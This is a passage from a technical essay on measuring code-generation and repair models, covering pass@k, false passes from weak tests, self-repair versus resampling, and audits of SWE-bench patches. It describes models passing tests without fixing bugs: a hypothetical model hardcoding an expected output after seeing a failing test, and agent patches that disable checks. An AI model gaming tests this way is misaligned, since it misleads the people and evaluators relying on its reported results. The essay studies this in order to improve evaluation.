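The share of false passes rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama-3.1-70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

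Iyengar later extended their analysis, using their stored programs from 17 models along with new data. The extended formula allows for both errors of a test suite. Suppose the tests accept a right program with probability τ and a wrong one with probability φ, so that any given attempt passes with probability s = τp + φ(1 − p). If the user picks at random among the passing programs, then:

chance of ending up with a right program = (τp/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k)

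For example, let p = 0.3, τ = 1 and φ = 0.1. With ten attempts, the measured pass@10 is 99.0%, and the chance that at least one attempt is correct is 97.2%. The chance that the user gets a correct program is only 80.3%, and more attempts can't raise it above 81.1%.

Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that passed HumanEval's original tests was higher for stronger models, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier study by Stroebl and colleagues, which measured the share of passing programs that were wrong. Suppose a weak model is right in 5% of attempts and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass. Then 22% of its passing programs are wrong. If a strong model is right in 85% of attempts and 31% of its wrong programs pass, the figure is 5%. The strong model's mistakes are harder to detect, but it makes fewer of them, so they are a smaller share of its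 passing programs.

Iyengar's data also show that the pessimistic conclusion does not always hold. On CodeContests, the tests that come with each problem rarely accepted wrong programs. Increasing the budget per problem from the price of 4 samples of an 8-billion-parameter model to the price of 256 raised the share of problems truly solved from 2.9% to 15.3%. So resampling against good tests can keep solving more problems as the budget grows, and the low ceilings on HumanEval are partly due to its weak tests.

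### What stronger tests cost

Better tests, the natural reply to Stroebl and colleagues, do reduce false passes. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports that adding generated tests to 300 problems cut the average share of wrong programs that passed, f, from 8.27% to 2.11%. For a problem with these average rates that the model can't solve, the measured pass@10 would fall from 58% to 19%. At k = 50 it would fall only from 99% to 66%, because the score depends roughly on f multiplied by k. To keep the measured score of an unsolvable problem below 5%, f has to be below about 0.05/k, or 0.0005 for k = 100.

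With 200 attempts at each HumanEval problem, the original suite needs about 315,000 test runs per model, and HumanEval+ needs about 25 million. To save computing time, Liu and colleagues also made a reduced version with 16 tests per problem. They chose tests that together ran the same parts of the reference solution, caught the same planted bugs and rejected the same wrong programs from other models. The smaller suite could still miss new kinds of mistakes made by a new model.

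Checking the new tests is harder than running them. An extra test can never create a false pass, but it can reject correct programs if its expected output is wrong or its input breaks the rules of the problem. Xie and colleagues required every input to be legal and used eight accepted solutions to determine the expected output, with a slow but simple solution to resolve disagreements. Across the five agents, these checks discarded the failures of 1,094 programs that had failed only on illegal inputs, more than the 906 programs they confirmed as wrong.

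Model-written tests are unreliable unless they are checked. In *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026), only 75.6% of the model-written tests for APPS problems had the correct expected output, and 70.8% for CodeContests. If errors occurred independently at the APPS rate, a correct program would pass a set of ten such tests only 6% of the time.

Adding more tests of the same kind also helps less and less, because they tend to catch the same mistakes. Ma and colleagues approximate the effect by treating n tests as equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between them. For example, if each test catches a wrong program 10% of the time and ρ is 0.05, 100 tests are equivalent to about 17 independent ones and catch 83% of wrong programs. Adding more tests would never raise that above 88%. In their experiments with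 randomly generated inputs, the detection rate leveled off below 100%.

The problem is worse when the model that writes the tests has misunderstood the task. *Verification Trap* (2026) studies tasks whose descriptions contain a false premise. On HumanEval+, a selector choosing among 64 candidate programs made avoidable wrong choices about as often with 30 model-written tests as with 5.

To catch more wrong solutions, Ma and colleagues have a model compare correct and incorrect human solutions and write tests aimed at the differences. The resulting suites caught 90.6% of wrong submissions on their benchmark, but they caught every known wrong submission for only 32.6% of problems.

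Audited tests still miss faults. After the repairs to CodeAssay, Siddeeq and colleagues planted 4,008 small faults in the reference solutions, and the hidden tests used for grading caught 74.8% of them. This is a lower bound on the detection rate, since some of the planted changes may not have altered what the program does. Farrag ran the strongest public tests available on the programs labelled correct, excluded the programs that failed, and later found defects in 79 of the rest.

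## What counts as one attempt in repair

Pass@k applies to repair unchanged if every attempt starts from the same state. Suppose an evaluator gives a model the report of the Django username bug five times and restores the project's original files each time. The evaluator runs the hidden tests only after all five attempts, so the model never learns how its earlier patches did. The attempts are independent and have the same success probability p, as with five attempts at a short function, so the counting formula applies.

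An agent might write a patch, run the project's existing tests, find that it has broken something, and rewrite the patch a dozen times before submitting it. All of that is one attempt, because nothing that happens inside one run affects the others. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the word "trial" for an attempt and defines pass@k over trials. Bjarnason and colleagues likewise counted each agent run once, however many edits it contained.

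Pass@k becomes problematic when a model learns how one attempt failed before making the next, or when an evaluator counts successive patches from a single run as separate attempts.

### When each attempt builds on the last

In self-repair, a model writes a program, the evaluator runs it against tests, and the model receives the failed program and the error message and writes a new version. This can go on for several rounds. The rounds depend on one another, and the chance of passing changes from round to round. If p_j is the chance that round j passes when all the earlier rounds have failed, then:

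chance of passing within k rounds = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_k)

For fresh attempts, every p_j is the same and this is the usual formula. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time on its first try, two fresh attempts succeed 51% of the time. If the error message raises the chance in the second round to 50%, a first try plus one repair succeeds 65% of the time. If the failed program instead leads the model to repeat its mistake, and the chance drops to 10%, a first try plus one repair succeeds only 37% of the time. An evaluator can't predict from p alone which of these will happen.

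Repair success depends on the kind of error. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) tested seven models with up to four rounds of repair on HumanEval. The models fixed about 77% of the programs that had crashed on an undefined name and 66% of those with syntax errors, but only 45% of those that ran and gave a wrong answer. An undefined name points to the fault, whereas a wrong answer gives little clue to its cause.

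One of the models, Llama 3.3 70B, solved 136 of the 164 problems (83%) at its first attempt. The first round of repair solved 11 of the remaining 28 (39%), the second 2 of 17 (12%), the third 3 of 15, and the fourth 1 of 12. The success rate of fresh attempts would also decline, because the easy problems drop out first, so these figures don't prove that repair becomes less effective on any one problem. For the same reason, the fair comparison for the 39% is how often a fresh attempt solves the same 28 problems, not the 83% from the first attempt.

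Fresh attempts and repairs also differ in how much compute they use. For a fresh attempt, the model reads the problem and writes a program. For a repair, it also reads the failed program and the error message, and often explains the fault before writing the new code.

### Rounds and runs

The proof that the counting formula is unbiased requires every group of k attempts to be alike, and groups of repair rounds are not. Suppose a run fails twice and then passes. Treating its rounds as three attempts with one pass gives an estimated pass@2 of 2/3, because two of the three possible pairs include the passing round. One of those pairs is rounds 1 and 3, but the model wrote its third program after seeing the second fail. The run's only two-round result is a failure, because its first two rounds both failed.

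The resulting bias can be large. If the model that passes 30% of the time at first and 50% of the time after one failure stops when it passes or after two rounds, its pass rate c/n is 1 in 30% of runs, 1/2 in 35% and 0 in 35%. The average is 47.5%, although the model's true pass@1 is 30%. Stopping at the first pass causes 10.5 points of this error, and would do so even if each attempt were fresh. The increase in p after a failure causes the other 7 points.

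The formula works again if each attempt is a whole run. Suppose a model makes ten independent runs of up to five rounds each, and four end in a pass. The estimated pass@1 is 40%, and the estimated pass@2 is 1 − C(6, 2)/C(10, 2), or 67%. Two runs can include up to ten patches, so this pass@2 isn't comparable with a pass@2 for single patches.

The first two rounds of an eight-round run are a valid two-round run if the model's behaviour doesn't depend on how many rounds remain. An evaluator can therefore make one set of long runs and count how many passed within one round, within two, and so on. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, obtained whole curves this way from runs of up to eight retries.

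### Counting a repair tree

Studies of self-repair have often compared it with a single attempt, which credits the feedback with gains that might come from simply trying again. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying GPT Self-Repair for Code Generation*, asked whether repair does better than drawing more fresh programs on the same budget. They later published the work as *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*

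In their set-up, the model first writes a number of independent programs, n_p. If none passes the tests, the model receives each failed program with its error message and writes n_fr repairs of it, each with a short explanation of the fault. This produces a tree, with the problem at the root, the initial programs as branches and their repairs as leaves. The tree succeeds if any program in it passes. In the later version of the paper, Olausson and colleagues compared each tree with this number of fresh programs:

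k = n_p + n_p × n_fr

Ten initial programs with three repairs each count as 40 programs, so they are compared with 40 fresh ones. Programs within a repair tree depend on one another, but separate trees for the same problem are independent, so a tree has a well-defined success rate.

To save compute, Olausson and colleagues stored one large tree per problem, with 50 initial programs and up to 25 repairs of each, and drew 1,000 smaller trees from it for every setting. They acknowledged that this reuse could distort the results, and kept the repair trees much smaller than the stored one. The fresh-program baseline, however, drew up to 50 programs from the same 50. If the draws repeated programs, as the plug-in estimate in effect does, they would have understated the baseline at the largest budgets and made repair look better than it was.

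The 2023 experiments used 300 APPS problems and a temperature of 0.8. GPT-4 solved 70% with ten initial programs and three repairs of each, and 71% with 25 initial programs and one repair of each. In both cases, it solved 65% when it used the same number of tokens to write new programs instead. GPT-3.5 never did better with repair than without it. The later version added HumanEval, where repair helped both GPT-3.5 and Code Llama, although neither gained much on APPS. In a master's thesis from the same year, van der Vleuten trained small models to repair their own programs and concluded that repairing at test time was probably worse than drawing the same number of samples.

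For a given budget, writing more initial programs usually worked better than repairing each one more times. According to Olausson and colleagues, this is because a larger and more varied set is more likely to include a program that is nearly right.

The quality of the explanations also limited repair. Sixteen participants, mostly graduate students, explained the faults in 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. GPT-4's repairs passed 53% of the time when it used their explanations and 33% when it used its own. Of 80 explanations from each source, 32 of GPT-4's and 7 of the participants' were obviously inaccurate.

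### Pass@t

Counting each repair as one attempt leaves out the explanation, which the model also has to generate. Olausson and colleagues therefore proposed pass@t, which plots the share of problems solved against t, the average number of tokens generated. Because t is an average, it does not set a limit at which generation stops. Each choice of n_p and n_fr gives one point on the graph, and sampling fresh programs without repair gives a curve for comparison.

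Switching to pass@t can reverse a result. Suppose the model stops as soon as a program passes. A fresh program takes 200 tokens and passes 30% of the time, while a repair takes 300 tokens, including its explanation, and passes 40% of the time.

| Strategy | Most programs written | Problems solved | Average tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One program, then one repair | 2 | 58% | 410 |
| Two fresh programs | 2 | 51% | 340 |
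| Three fresh programs | 3 | 66% | 438 |

If each program counts as one attempt, repair solves more problems than fresh sampling, 58% to 51%. But at 410 tokens, a mixture of the two fresh-sampling strategies would solve about 61%, which is more than repair.

The order in which programs and repairs are generated also affects the number of tokens used. Olausson and colleagues compared generating all the initial programs before any repairs with finishing the repairs of one program before starting the next, as someone using a chat assistant might. Repair was somewhat less useful with the second approach, especially when newly generated programs already passed often.

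Pass@t counts only the tokens the model generates. Repair prompts are longer than fresh ones because they contain the failed program and its error, and an agent may reread large parts of a project in every run. For such systems, money or total tokens would be a better measure of the resources used.

### Repair against resampling

Arimbur compared the two strategies on newer models, allowing at most five attempts per problem. The table gives the HumanEval results, with token counts for both the prompts and the generated text.

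| Model | Solved with repair | Tokens | Solved with resampling (pass@5) | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 195,000 | 79.9% | 219,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 112,000 | 90.9% | 231,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 155,000 | 86.0% | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 102,000 | 92.7% | 223,000 |

Repair matched or beat resampling for every model but the smallest and used 11% to 54% fewer tokens. The leads are small, though, and the 2.4-point lead for Llama 3.3 70B amounts to four problems.

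Arimbur points out that the repair runs used a temperature of 0 and included error messages, while the resampling runs used a temperature of 0.8 and had no feedback. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the temperature.

Repair probably also saved tokens because it stopped as soon as a program passed, whereas the pass@5 estimate needs all five samples for every problem. For Llama 3.3 70B, the estimate took 820 samples of about 280 tokens each, while repair took 236 programs of about 475 tokens each. A user with tests would also stop resampling at the first pass. If the model's fresh samples passed about as often as its first attempts in the repair runs, this would take roughly 250 samples, or 70,000 tokens, fewer than repair used. The same rough calculation favours resampling for all four models. Some of repair's extra tokens are prompt tokens, which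 usually cost less, so the difference in price would be smaller than the difference in tokens.

Verma's experiment removes both problems. It used one temperature, 0.8, for all retries and stopped every strategy at the first pass. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder attempted the 378 problems of MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests. Each model wrote one program at temperature 0 and had up to eight retries if it failed. What the model received before a retry varied:

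| Added to the original prompt | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (resampling) | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Its failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Its failed program and the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the fault first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The two smaller models did best with no feedback. At 7 billion parameters, the strategies were statistically tied. Resampling generated the fewest tokens at every size, and asking the 7-billion-parameter model for a diagnosis took 2.5 times as many. Showing a model the test output made no detectable difference compared with telling it only that its code had failed.

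Verma's explanation is that a model shown its own program tends to edit it instead of starting again. When models were shown their failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh retries. The penalty was largest for the weakest models, whose first programs were presumably the worst starting points. The result also held for a second model family, DeepSeek-Coder.

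Retrying with the test output raised the smallest model's score by 12.2 points over a single attempt, but the score was still 6.1 points lower than with resampling. Both figures come from the same programs.

These experiments cover short functions and models of at most 7 billion parameters, so they don't settle the matter for current agents. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each model could make five whole agent runs per task. The runs were either independent or sequential, and each sequential run after the first started from a summary of the previous one.

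The better strategy depended on whether the models received test results. When the models had no access to the tests, independent runs scored 72.3% on average, with the model choosing its own best run, and sequential runs scored 69.3%. When the model learned after each run whether it had passed the scoring tests, sequential runs reached a pass@5 of 87.1% and independent runs 82.0%. In each condition, the same strategy did better for all three models. The feedback may have helped the models understand the task or only satisfy its tests, and the experiment can't show which, because it used the same tests for feedback and scoring.

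### When the scoring tests guide the search

Ordinary pass@k already uses the scoring tests to pick out a passing attempt, but the tests don't affect what the model writes. If the model can run those tests or see their results, the score measures how often a search guided by the tests finds a program that passes them.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model must write a function that sums the odd numbers at even positions in a list, and the error message reports that the input [5, 8, 7, 1] should have given 12. The model could add two lines that return 12 for exactly that list. If it did this after every failure, it would pass a fixed suite of eight tests after at most eight repairs, even if its code never computed the sum. Independent attempts would almost never produce that program, because the model would not have the test inputs unless it had memorised them.

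Hiding a test's code doesn't solve the problem if the model still learns whether its patches pass. Wu and colleagues therefore classify a test as visible whenever its result guides the choice of patches, even if the model never sees its code. They count a test as held out only if both its content and its results stay hidden until the search is over.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether gains made this way carry over to other tasks. They let a model revise an agent's harness (the prompts, tools and control software around the model) after seeing test results. On the tasks used for the revisions, pass@5 reached 79.0%, compared with 67.6% for a single run with the original harness. They then repeated the process, using 45 tasks to revise the harness, 10 to choose the best version and 34 to measure the final result. On those 34, the original and revised harnesses both averaged 63.2% with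 one run per task.

### Refining patches against generated tests

Most bug reports arrive without a test, so many repair systems have a model write one. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured how reliable such tests are on TDD-Bench Verified, a set of 449 bugs from SWE-bench Verified. For each bug, one existing system wrote a patch and another wrote a test to reproduce the bug, both using the same model. The benchmark's own tests stayed hidden until the final evaluation.

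With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50 of the 229 patches that passed the generated tests failed the hidden evaluation (21.8%). With GPT-4o, 58 of 176 failed (33.0%).

Ahmed and colleagues then had each model work on the patches that had failed the generated tests. The model received the test, the execution logs and other details, and could change the patch, the test or both, up to 15 times. Among patches that passed the generated tests, the share that failed the hidden evaluation rose to 25.5% (64 of 251) for Claude and 35.9% (71 of 198) for GPT-4o.

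These totals mix the refined patches with those that passed at the start. Of the 22 Claude patches that passed the generated tests only after refinement, 14 failed the hidden evaluation, as did 13 of GPT-4o's 22. Claude's other eight succeeded, but one had already passed the hidden tests before refinement, and refinement broke two good patches, so the net gain was five bugs. If the generated tests had been used for scoring, refinement would have appeared to solve 22 more bugs and raised the result from 51% to 56% of the benchmark.

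In one of the bugs, for example, Django's administration pages displayed read-only JSON data in Python's notation, with single quotes instead of double ones. The generated test checked one simple value, and the first patch failed it. The refined patch passed by converting the value to JSON, but it returned the placeholder for empty fields if the conversion failed. The hidden tests also included a value that can't be converted to JSON, which Django should still display in Python's notation. The refined patch showed the placeholder instead.

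When the models were told only that the generated test had failed, without seeing the test, the number of Claude's newly passing patches fell from 22 to 14. Eight of those 14 still failed the hidden evaluation, as did 11 of GPT-4o's 16 newly passing patches.

Wu and colleagues caution that they tested one refinement procedure with two models, so their result doesn't show that all test-guided repair makes patches worse. The net gain of five bugs supports that caution. Better tests didn't remove the problem, though. When Ahmed and colleagues let the models refine their patches against the developers' reproducing tests, 5.8% of Claude's passing patches and 11.3% of GPT-4o's broke regression tests.

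### What a repair score has to state

Readers can't tell from a score's label what the evaluator measured. Arimbur and Verma both use "pass@1" for the share of problems solved after several rounds, since each round produces one program. Wang and colleagues report 82.0% for independent runs under both pass@1 and pass@5, apparently because they had already used the tests to pick the best of five runs.

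A reader needs to know what counts as an attempt, the budget, the feedback, and which tests could influence the model. The table gives these details for the studies above.

| Study | One attempt | Budget per problem | Feedback | Did the scoring tests guide the model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olausson and colleagues | A program, initial or repaired | Up to 50 programs | Error message, with an explanation | Yes |
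| Arimbur | A program | 5 programs | Error message | Yes |
| Verma, with test output | A program | 1 program and 8 retries | Failing input, with expected and actual output | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues, with tests | An agent run | 5 runs | Summary of the last run and its verdict | Yes |
| Ahmed and colleagues, main experiment | A patch with all its refinements | Up to 15 refinements | Generated test and execution logs | No |

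The budget should include the stopping rule and say whether the tokens include prompts, since both can change which strategy appears to use fewer tokens. The description of the feedback should include the wording of the repair prompt. In Arimbur's tests, two rounds of repair brought Llama 3.3 70B to 87.8% with a plain error message and to 96.3% with instructions to reason through the error step by step. Part of that gap is noise, because the two runs differed by 3 points before any repair.

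If the model used feedback from the scoring tests, the evaluator can still report the result as the success rate of a search. To estimate how well the patches work beyond those tests, the evaluator needs a second set of tests whose results the model has never received, and should run it once, on the final patch.

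## Patches that pass and patches that are correct

A plausible patch passes the evaluator's tests. A correct patch fixes the bug for all inputs, including those the tests don't cover, and breaks nothing else. For code repair, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k patches is plausible.

### How a wrong patch passes

A program with a bug already passes most of its tests, whereas an empty answer fails the tests when a model has to write a function from scratch. Suppose a project has 1,000 tests and the bug makes two of them fail. A patch that changes nothing still passes the other 998, so only the two failing tests can show whether the bug is gone.

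Two tests seldom cover every way a bug can appear. SWE-bench includes a problem from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts, in which a curve-fitting function can't handle missing data. The test that reproduces the bug has missing values in both x and y. One agent's patch removes the missing values from each list separately and raises an error if the lists then differ in length. It passes the test but still raises an error when only x has missing values. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) exposed this flaw by adding a test for that case.

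A patch can also pass by switching off the code that raises the error. SymPy, a Python library for algebra, raises an error when a user creates a point with imaginary coordinates. With automatic evaluation turned off, it also raised the error for the point (1, 2). SymPy's developers corrected the check. The agent CodeStory instead wrote a patch that skips the check whenever evaluation is off, so SymPy accepts imaginary coordinates in that mode. The benchmark's tests don't include such a point, so the patch passes. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) opens with this example. A model writing a new HumanEval function can't pass this way, because there is no existing check to switch off.

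### Plausible patches before language models

Repair researchers ran into this problem long before language models wrote patches. Early tools made many small changes to a faulty program, ran the tests on each version and kept one that passed. In 2015, Qi, Long, Achour and Rinard re-examined the patches that several such tools had reported as successes. They found that most were incorrect (summarised in Nafis, 2026, *Decided or Open?*) and that faulty test set-ups had let many through. Wu and colleagues describe one of these set-ups, used for bugs in the PHP interpreter, in which the patched interpreter helped judge its own tests.

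In the same year, Smith, Barr, Le Goues and Brun used one set of tests to create patches and an independently written set to judge them. When a patch passed the first set but failed tests in the second, they called it overfitting, a term from machine learning for a model that fits its training data but does poorly on new data. Patches made with stronger tests did better on the independent set. Patches by novice programmers overfitted too, and trimming a patch to its smallest working form did not remove the problem.

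Wrong plausible patches can far outnumber correct ones. *Attention* (2022), a study of ways to check patches, ran the repair tool PraPR on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects. PraPR edits compiled code one line at a time, and 1,988 of its patches passed all the tests. Two people compared each of these with the developer's fix, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 83 correct, or about 4%.

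That 4% does not apply to other tools. PraPR tries edits mechanically, and a bug with a hundred wrong plausible patches counts a hundred times in that figure. About half of the 2,274 Defects4J patches assembled for *On the Effectiveness of Code Representation in Deep Learning-Based Automated Patch Correctness* (2026) are correct, partly because the researchers added developers' own patches for balance. The same pool includes 15 patches from Kali, which repairs programs only by removing functionality, and none of them is correct.

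More attempts can even make the results worse. Wu and colleagues cite a study by Long and Rinard of two early tools that searched through possible patches in order. When a tool stopped at an early plausible patch, widening the search led to fewer correct repairs, because the tool came across more wrong plausible patches before reaching a correct one. Pass@k can't show this decline because it never falls as k grows.

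### Plausible@k and valid@k

The direct remedy is to compute pass@k from correct patches instead of plausible ones. Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, counted both for Passerine, a simple repair agent that runs on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They ran the agent 20 times on each of 178 bugs from Google's internal bug tracker. They called a patch plausible if it passed the tests that reproduce the bug, and valid if its behaviour matched that of the developer's fix. One researcher judged each patch and consulted two others on complex cases.

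They then plotted plausible@k, the probability that at least one of k runs produces a plausible patch, beside valid@k, the same probability for a valid patch. With all 20 runs, the results depended heavily on where the bug report came from:

| Source of the report | Bugs | With a plausible patch | With a valid patch | Valid as a share of plausible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sanitizers | 50 | 78% | 62% | 79% |
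| Test-order checker | 50 | 68% | 24% | 35% |
| People | 78 | 25.6% | 17.9% | 70% |

Sanitizers are tools that check a running program for errors such as reading outside an array. The test-order checker looks for tests whose result depends on which tests ran before them. Each of its reports gives one order in which a test fails, and a patch counts as plausible if the tests pass in that order. Such a patch can still leave the test dependent on others, which is why the two curves are so far apart for these bugs. Rondon and colleagues suggest running the tests in additional orders.

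For bugs that people reported, the evaluators ran the tests that the developer had committed with the fix, which the agent never saw. Rondon and colleagues call this a strict criterion, and the curves for plausible and valid patches end only 7.7 points apart. The gap is small partly because the agent produced a plausible patch for only 20 of the 78 bugs. For 6 of those 20, no patch was valid. Among the sanitizer bugs, 8 of the 39 with a plausible patch had no valid one. These counts are too small to tell which kind of bug has the more reliable tests.

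The counting formula also estimates valid@k, with the number of valid patches among the n attempts in place of c.

Suppose 8 of 20 patches for a bug are plausible and 2 of those are valid. The estimated plausible@5 is 94.9%, and the estimated valid@5 is 44.7%.

Someone has to read the plausible patches to find the valid ones, so the work grows as the agent produces more plausible patches. Like pass@k, valid@k assumes that somebody can pick out a successful sample. In the example, valid@20 is 100%, but a developer who chose at random among the eight plausible patches would get a valid one only a quarter of the time. A reviewer who compares patches with the developer's fix may also reject a patch that behaves differently but acceptably.

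### Audits of SWE-bench Verified

Several groups have re-examined patches that agents submitted to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Their headline percentages have different denominators and shouldn't be compared directly.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. Wang, Pradel and Liu therefore first ran every test file in each project on all 877 plausible patches from three agents, and 68 patches failed a test that the developers' fix passes.

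They then built PatchDiff, which gives a language model the agent's patch and the developer's and prompts it to write a test that passes with only one of them. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times with each patch and discards tests that give inconsistent results. It found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches.

A difference is not necessarily an error, because the two patches may behave differently only on inputs that the program was never supposed to handle. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 by hand and judged 22 wrong, 4 right and 51 uncertain. Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 fixed the reported bug but broke something else, and 6 fixed it only for some inputs.

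Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate that about 11% of plausible patches are wrong, which would inflate the agents' scores by about 6 points. This amounts to applying the sample's rate of 22 in 77 to all 260 patches and adding the 23 that only the wider developer tests caught. The estimate treats every uncertain patch as correct, and if all of them were wrong, the share would be about 31%.

UTBoost also uses a language model to write extra tests, and flags a problem when an agent's patch and the developer's patch get different results. It found weak tests for 26 of the 500 problems. Agents on the leaderboard had 584 passing patches for those 26 problems, and 92 of those patches (15.7%) were wrong. That percentage applies only to problems with tests known to be weak.

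*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests more aggressively. Its system first writes tests for the lines of code that the developer's fix affects. A language model then produces wrong variants of the fix that still pass, and the system writes further tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents, or 19.8%, across half of the 500 problems. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. On a sample of 150 problems from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, the average score fell by 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified, so the harder problems did not have better tests.

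It is less clear how many of the 2,184 patches are really wrong. One bug report concerned how Django starts the command-line client for the PostgreSQL database. The developer's fix converts the password to text before giving it to the client. Patches from 25 agents skip the conversion and pass the original tests, which use only text passwords. They fail a test that SWE-ABS added, which uses a password of another type. The paper's summary of the bug report mentions no such passwords, so a reader could reasonably call these patches either incomplete or correct.

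Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, checked a sample of 90 Django patches, 60 of which SWE-ABS had rejected. They overturned 8 of the 60 rejections, mostly because the failing test checked a detail that the bug report doesn't specify, such as the name of a helper function. They also found 3 wrong patches among the 30 that SWE-ABS had accepted. For each of the other 52 rejected patches, they used a language model to classify whether the bug report required the behaviour that the patch had failed to show. The result was yes for 6, no for 32 and unclear for 14. Shen and colleagues say a person should redo this step, and the sample covers only one project. Even so, the 19.8% is better read as the share of patches that fail stricter tests than as the share that are wrong.

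HumanEval+ lowered pass@k by up to 28.9% for functions written from scratch, but these rates don't show that the gap is larger for repair, because the models, problems and added tests all differ. The repair audits also cover only agents submitted by the end of 2025, when the top score was 78.8%, so they don't show how often today's agents produce passing patches that are wrong.

### Correct patches that fail

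Stronger tests are more likely to reject a correct patch. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected their new tests by hand and found that the tests for 53 of the 500 problems checked details specific to the developer's fix. They rewrote these tests before calculating the 19.8%. Leaving out the 53 problems would have reduced the rejections to 1,683, or 15.2%.

Rondon and colleagues avoided some of these errors by excluding any bug whose tests depend on an exact name or text that a programmer couldn't work out from the bug report or the existing code. A correct patch for such a bug would nearly always fail the tests.

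The harness, the software that runs the tests and records the results, also causes errors. SWE-bench extracts test names from the logs by pattern matching. When the log entry for one Django test ran over two lines, the harness recorded part of a comment, "Regression for #9362", as the test's name. UTBoost's corrected harness changed the list of expected test results for 271 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. It also showed that 79 patches recorded as passing were wrong.

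Harness errors can also turn correct patches into failures, and Nafis found a way to count these failures without running anything. Language models often reproduce the developer's fix word for word. If the whole fix lies inside the function that the model rewrote, the copy must pass, so any recorded failure is a harness error. Nafis checked an archive of Defects4J patches published with RepairLLaMA, a model trained for repair. The archive records 201 of 1,871 such copies as failing, or 10.7%.

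The error rate differed between models. On the 51 bugs for which both GPT-4 and RepairLLaMA produced copies, the archive lists 33.5% of GPT-4's copies as failing and 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's. Nafis re-ran 80 of the archive's failed copies, and 68 of the 71 that gave a clear result passed. If the harness rejected each model's other correct patches at the same rate as its copies, GPT-4's pass@1 would be about a third too low and RepairLLaMA's only slightly too low.

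However, most recorded failures are real. Nafis also re-ran 160 failed patches that were not copies, from the five model set-ups with the most harness errors. Of the 152 that gave a clear result, 147 failed again.

### Choosing a patch without the hidden tests

A developer with a new bug report has no hidden tests, but can have the agent write a test that reproduces the bug and keep only the patches that pass it. In *SWT-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for writing such tests, this filter doubled the share of the agents' kept patches that were correct (their precision).

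A filter can also reject correct patches, which lowers its recall, the share of correct patches it accepts. *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many wrong patches tests reject and how many correct ones they accept, using 82,579 agent-written patches for 619 bugs and features. It counted a patch as correct if it passed the official tests. Tests written by GPT-5.6-sol rejected 89% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests were more balanced, rejecting 74% of the wrong patches and accepting 76% of the correct ones.

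Suppose a developer has 300 patches, of which 100 are correct, roughly the proportion in this benchmark. At those rates the filters would give:

| Tests written by | Correct patches kept | Wrong patches kept | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 100 | 200 | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 50 | 23 | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76 | 52 | 60% |

GPT-5.6-sol's tests suit a developer who has many patches for each bug and can lose half of the correct ones and still have some left. If there are only two or three patches, these stricter tests may reject them all.

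Few generated tests classify every patch correctly. The best set-up, GPT-5.6-sol, reproduced the problem, accepted all of the correct patches and rejected all of the wrong ones on 9.2% of the tasks. One of its failures involves a setting in the web server Caddy that lists several network addresses. The generated test ignores the order of the addresses, although the official tests check it. It also requires an error when the list is empty, which the official tests do not check. The bug report doesn't specify either behaviour, so it is also debatable whether the official tests labelled these patches correctly.

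Another option is to have a model review each patch. Shen and colleagues gave their 90 Django patches to three Claude models that could read the code and run their own tests. At the highest of three effort settings, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones. If one in six incoming patches is wrong, keeping only the patches such a reviewer accepts would raise the share of correct patches from 83% to 91%. That is a useful improvement, but no model caught more than 55% of the wrong patches at any setting.

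### Comparing methods when some patches are unchecked

Reviewers rarely read every plausible patch, so comparisons between repair methods often depend on patches that nobody has checked. Researchers usually count these patches as wrong, drop them, or accept them as correct because they pass the tests, and this choice can change which method comes out ahead. Nafis instead calculates the range of possible results, depending on which unchecked patches are correct.

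Nafis's example of the calculation uses four bugs and two methods, A and B, which each propose one patch per bug.

| Bug | A's patch | B's patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Correct | Wrong |
| 2 | The same patch as B | The same patch as A |
| 3 | Passes the tests, unchecked (patch a) | Wrong |
| 4 | Wrong | Passes the tests, unchecked (patch b) |

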